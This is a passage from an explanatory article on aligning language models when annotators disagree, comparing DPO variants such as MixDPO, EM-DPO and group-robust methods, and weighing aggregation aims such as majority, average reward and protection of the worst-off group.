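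Imai and colleagues also used held-out human labels to calculate the margin for each subgroup, defined as the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Under DPO, education groups with few annotators tended to have smaller margins than average. On PRISM, MixDPO's margin was at least as large as DPO's for every subgroup by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation.

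This is some evidence that MixDPO improves overall results without making them worse for small groups. But a larger average margin doesn't necessarily mean that more people get what they want. If the margin on one pair rises from 10 to 30 while the margin on another stays at −5, the average rises from 2.5 to 12.5, but the policy still ranks only one of the two pairs correctly.

The team also suggests using the variance of the learned strengths to measure how diverse a dataset's preferences are. The variance fell quickly on HH-RLHF and stayed higher on the other datasets. However, HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness labels can favour opposite responses, so a low variance doesn't mean the labels agree. Another reason for caution is that differences in response length can change a fitted scale of this kind even when the strength of preference stays the same (*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins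 for Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026).

### Simulated countries

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) reports a test of EM-DPO, which infers hidden groups of annotators and trains a policy for each. The 1,500 training users were simulated. Each answered 32 survey questions by sampling from the real distribution of answers in one of four countries, and the rejected response was a different answer picked at random. The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each method ranked correctly.

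| Country | Share of users | DPO | EM-DPO | DPO with known countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO was three points more accurate than DPO for Britain, the smallest group, and one point more accurate for Pakistan, but slightly less accurate for the other two countries. Its average over the four countries was half a point higher. Even this comparison favours EM-DPO, because DPO had only one policy, while the team scored each country with whichever EM-DPO policy had the highest average margin on that country's test data.

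Chidambaram and colleagues then combined the policies into one, aiming to keep the largest regret of any group small. The worst-off group's regret was 1.7, compared with 3.2 under plain DPO. They calculated regret from the implicit rewards of EM-DPO's own policies, so the algorithm reduced the quantity it was designed to reduce. No person or outside judge checked whether the worst-off group preferred the new answers.

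In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the same survey data to test a method that gives more weight to groups with high losses. They trained Gemma-2B on answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and compared plain IPO with the version of their method that uses IPO's loss. Over five runs, the group-robust version achieved a lower loss and higher accuracy for the country that fared worst. It shifted weight towards two countries whose answers the model had already ranked poorly before preference training.

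In this experiment, the prompt named the country, so the policy could give each country a different answer and didn't have to settle any conflict between them. The chosen response was always a country's most popular answer, so minorities within a country had no influence on training. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance.

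Neither team's main comparison includes MaxMin-RLHF, which uses separate reward models to protect the worst-off group. These results therefore can't show whether that group does worse when a developer avoids reward models.

These comparisons also omit Nash learning and self-play. The theory behind these methods allows for disagreement, including preference cycles, but training relies on a preference model that pools everyone's choices. A general win rate from one judge can show that such training improves answers, but not whether the policy satisfies each group. Chidambaram and colleagues describe Swamy and colleagues' self-play method as covering only homogeneous preferences. That understates the theory, but showing that a minority benefits would still require a test that scores the minority separately.

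### Teaching one model both sides

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, trained a single model to take whichever side of a conflict the prompt names. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning, trains on two answers to the same scenario, one for each of two opposed preferences, such as seeking and avoiding risk. The experiment measured how often the model picked an option that matched the preference in the prompt, averaged over both sides, and did not involve people who disagreed with each other.

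| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuning on both sides | DPO on both sides | Paired fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.9% | 79.6% | 75.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 59.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 88.9% |

Training a model on only one side of each conflict can make it less accurate on the other. When the team fine-tuned the smallest model this way, its accuracy rose from 48% to 85% on the side it was trained on and fell from 64% to 35% on the other. Most of the benefit came from including both sides in training, regardless of the loss function. With the two larger models, paired fine-tuning beat DPO on both sides by less than two points.

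On a second dataset, ordinary fine-tuning on both sides matched the paired method's best accuracy of 96.7%, and GPT-4o rated DPO's open-ended answers slightly higher. The abstract's claim of a "44.76% improvement" is doubtful, because the same number appears in the results as the accuracy on a harder version of the test.

A model can therefore represent opposed preferences when the one that applies is specified. In use, the model would have to identify which preference a person holds. Wang and colleagues infer this from a few of the user's past choices (three in their experiments).

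### What a 60–40 split can mean

A method can find groups only if the labels contain evidence of them. Suppose 60% of anonymous labels favour response A over response B. Each of these populations would produce that figure:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
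| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% don't mind and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

In the first population, the developer has a reason to personalise answers. In the second, everyone leans towards A and the labels for B may be noise. In the third, most people would accept either answer. The proof by Saravanan and colleagues implies that developers can't distinguish these populations using anonymous forced choices. At a 60–40 split, the share of people with no preference could be anything from 0% to 80%.

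Both remedies, repeating questions and offering a "no preference" option, require many labels. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous labels for each question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of labels and 64 labels that allowed "no preference". Datasets such as MultiPref have only a few labels per pair of responses, so a developer would have to pool similar pairs and assume that people disagree about them in the same way.

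### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a simpler change, which is to have people choose among three responses instead of two. An example shows why this helps. Half of a population likes long answers and half likes short ones. Someone who likes long answers values a long one at t, a medium one at 0 and a short one at −t, and the other half has the opposite values. Every pair of answers then splits the population 50–50, whatever the size of t. But the share who pick the medium answer from all three depends on t:

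| Strength of taste, t | Result for any pair | Share who pick medium from three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33% |
| 1 | 50–50 | 24% |
| 3 | 50–50 | 5% |

Unlike pairwise choices, three-way choices can distinguish a deeply divided population from an indifferent one. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that three-way choices can reveal the whole distribution of tastes even if each person makes only one choice.

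The theorem assumes an unlimited number of people, sufficiently varied responses, and rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes random errors in people's choices follow a logistic model. If some people pick the medium answer just because it is in the middle, a divided population would look more united than it is. Asking repeated questions doesn't depend on the logistic model.

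The experiment used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per simulated user. With three-way choices, EM-DPO ranked 58% of pairs correctly for each of the opposites. With two-way choices, its accuracy was 52% and 55%, and plain DPO's was 53% and 51%. For the third personality, three-way EM-DPO did worse than DPO, at 63% against 67%. Training with known personalities reached between 71% and 77%, so three-way EM-DPO left most of that gap open for the opposites. Some of its gain may come simply from the extra information in a choice among three responses instead of two.

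### What information about annotators can buy

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study what a developer gains from knowing more about annotators when the aim is the highest average reward. In one of their examples, three equally common types of people value summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
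| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. If the reference policy writes all three lengths equally often, DPO at β = 0.1 produces a medium summary 36% of the time. The policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty produces one less than 2% of the time.

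The error arises because DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of an average person. Shirali and colleagues add a correction:

share who prefer A to B ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · v

Here d is the average difference in reward between A and B, v is how much that difference varies between people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO uses only the first term. Anonymous labels can't reveal v, but collecting two labels from each person can, even if the two labels concern different prompts. A model trained on these paired labels estimates how often one person would make the same choice twice.

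In a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of people, DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The correction worked better when the team made it stronger than their theory recommends, which suggests that the approximation is rough.

With much more information, the developer can recover the best policy exactly, by having someone of every type label each pair and training only on the pairs where all types agree. In the summary example, all three types choose medium over short 2.5% of the time and short over medium 6.9% of the time. These odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of short match the sum of the three types' reward differences, so the developer can use a rescaled DPO loss to learn the average reward from the agreed pairs.

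The drawback is that training discards the other 91% of these comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types and Bradley-Terry choices, every direct loss that recovers the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. With ten types who each choose at random, training would keep only one comparison in 512.

They tested this loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF, relabelled by simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The policy's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, up from 67.4% with DPO. The test left out the method's main drawback, because the simulated types relabelled each pair until they agreed. Separate reward models did much better, reaching 89.6% with ordinary anonymous labels and 93.9% with unanimous ones.

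Shirali and colleagues suggest using every label by training a reward model for each type of person, averaging the models' scores and relabelling the pairs for DPO. This avoids reinforcement learning but brings back the reward models that DPO was supposed to remove. Disagreement between people is therefore a poor reason for giving up reward models, at least if the aim is the highest average reward and the developer can tell the types apart.

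### Which aim to choose

Even perfect data wouldn't determine what a policy should do about a conflict. In the earlier two-response example, 60% of people prefer A by 0.4 in utility and 40% prefer B by 1.0. If each group gets nothing from the response it likes less, and there is no KL penalty, different aims lead to these policies:

| Aim | Policy | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
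| Follow the majority | Always A | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Highest average | Always B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | A 71%, B 29% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Smallest regret for the worst-off group | A 29%, B 71% | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| A policy for each group | A or B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Protecting the worst-off group leads to opposite policies depending on whether "worst-off" is measured by utility or by regret. Using utility favours the larger group's response, because that group has less to gain, while using regret favours the smaller group's response, because that group has more to lose.

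Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging the groups' rewards. Preference labels don't determine where each group's scale starts, so a sound aim shouldn't depend on it. If the smaller group valued both responses 0.5 higher, its choices would be the same, but maximising the lowest utility would mean always writing A. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids this problem, and say that unequal weights would need a strong justification. Their proof covers rules that score a response using only the groups' rewards for that response. Regret also uses each group's best alternative, so the proof doesn't cover it, and it doesn't depend on where the scales start.

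A developer can accept the proof and still reject the average. In this example, the average gives the larger group nothing. It also requires comparing how much different people care, and their choices alone reveal that only under strong assumptions. Following the majority requires no such comparison, but a group that is always outvoted never benefits. Protecting the worst-off group prevents that, but a very small group can then determine the answer for everyone.

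Separate policies do best in the table because nobody has to compromise. They work well for matters of taste, such as length, if the developer can tell which group a user belongs to. They are harder to defend when one group wants flattery or false claims. Shirali and colleagues say that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. They also call the choice of aim a social and policy question. But An and Du point out that many systems combine people's preferences "without explicit normative scrutiny".

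### The data that are missing

Researchers could still test how well each method achieves a given aim. They would need real people who disagree, and the same people would label the training pairs and judge the trained policies. Each person would label enough pairs to show stable tastes, answer some questions again weeks later, and have a "no preference" option. Some questions would offer three responses. Researchers would also record traits that might explain disagreement, but withhold them from methods such as EM-DPO that are meant to infer groups.

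The comparison should include plain DPO, MixDPO, EM-DPO, group-robust DPO, MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning, all trained on the same labels and compared at the same KL divergence. A model that asks users what they prefer would be a useful baseline. People from each group would compare the policies' answers to new prompts, and researchers could report the average, the majority's verdict and the result for the worst-off group together.

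Researchers who recruited at random would have to collect about 20,000 judgements to get 1,000 from a group that makes up 5% of the population, so they would do better to recruit extra people from small groups.
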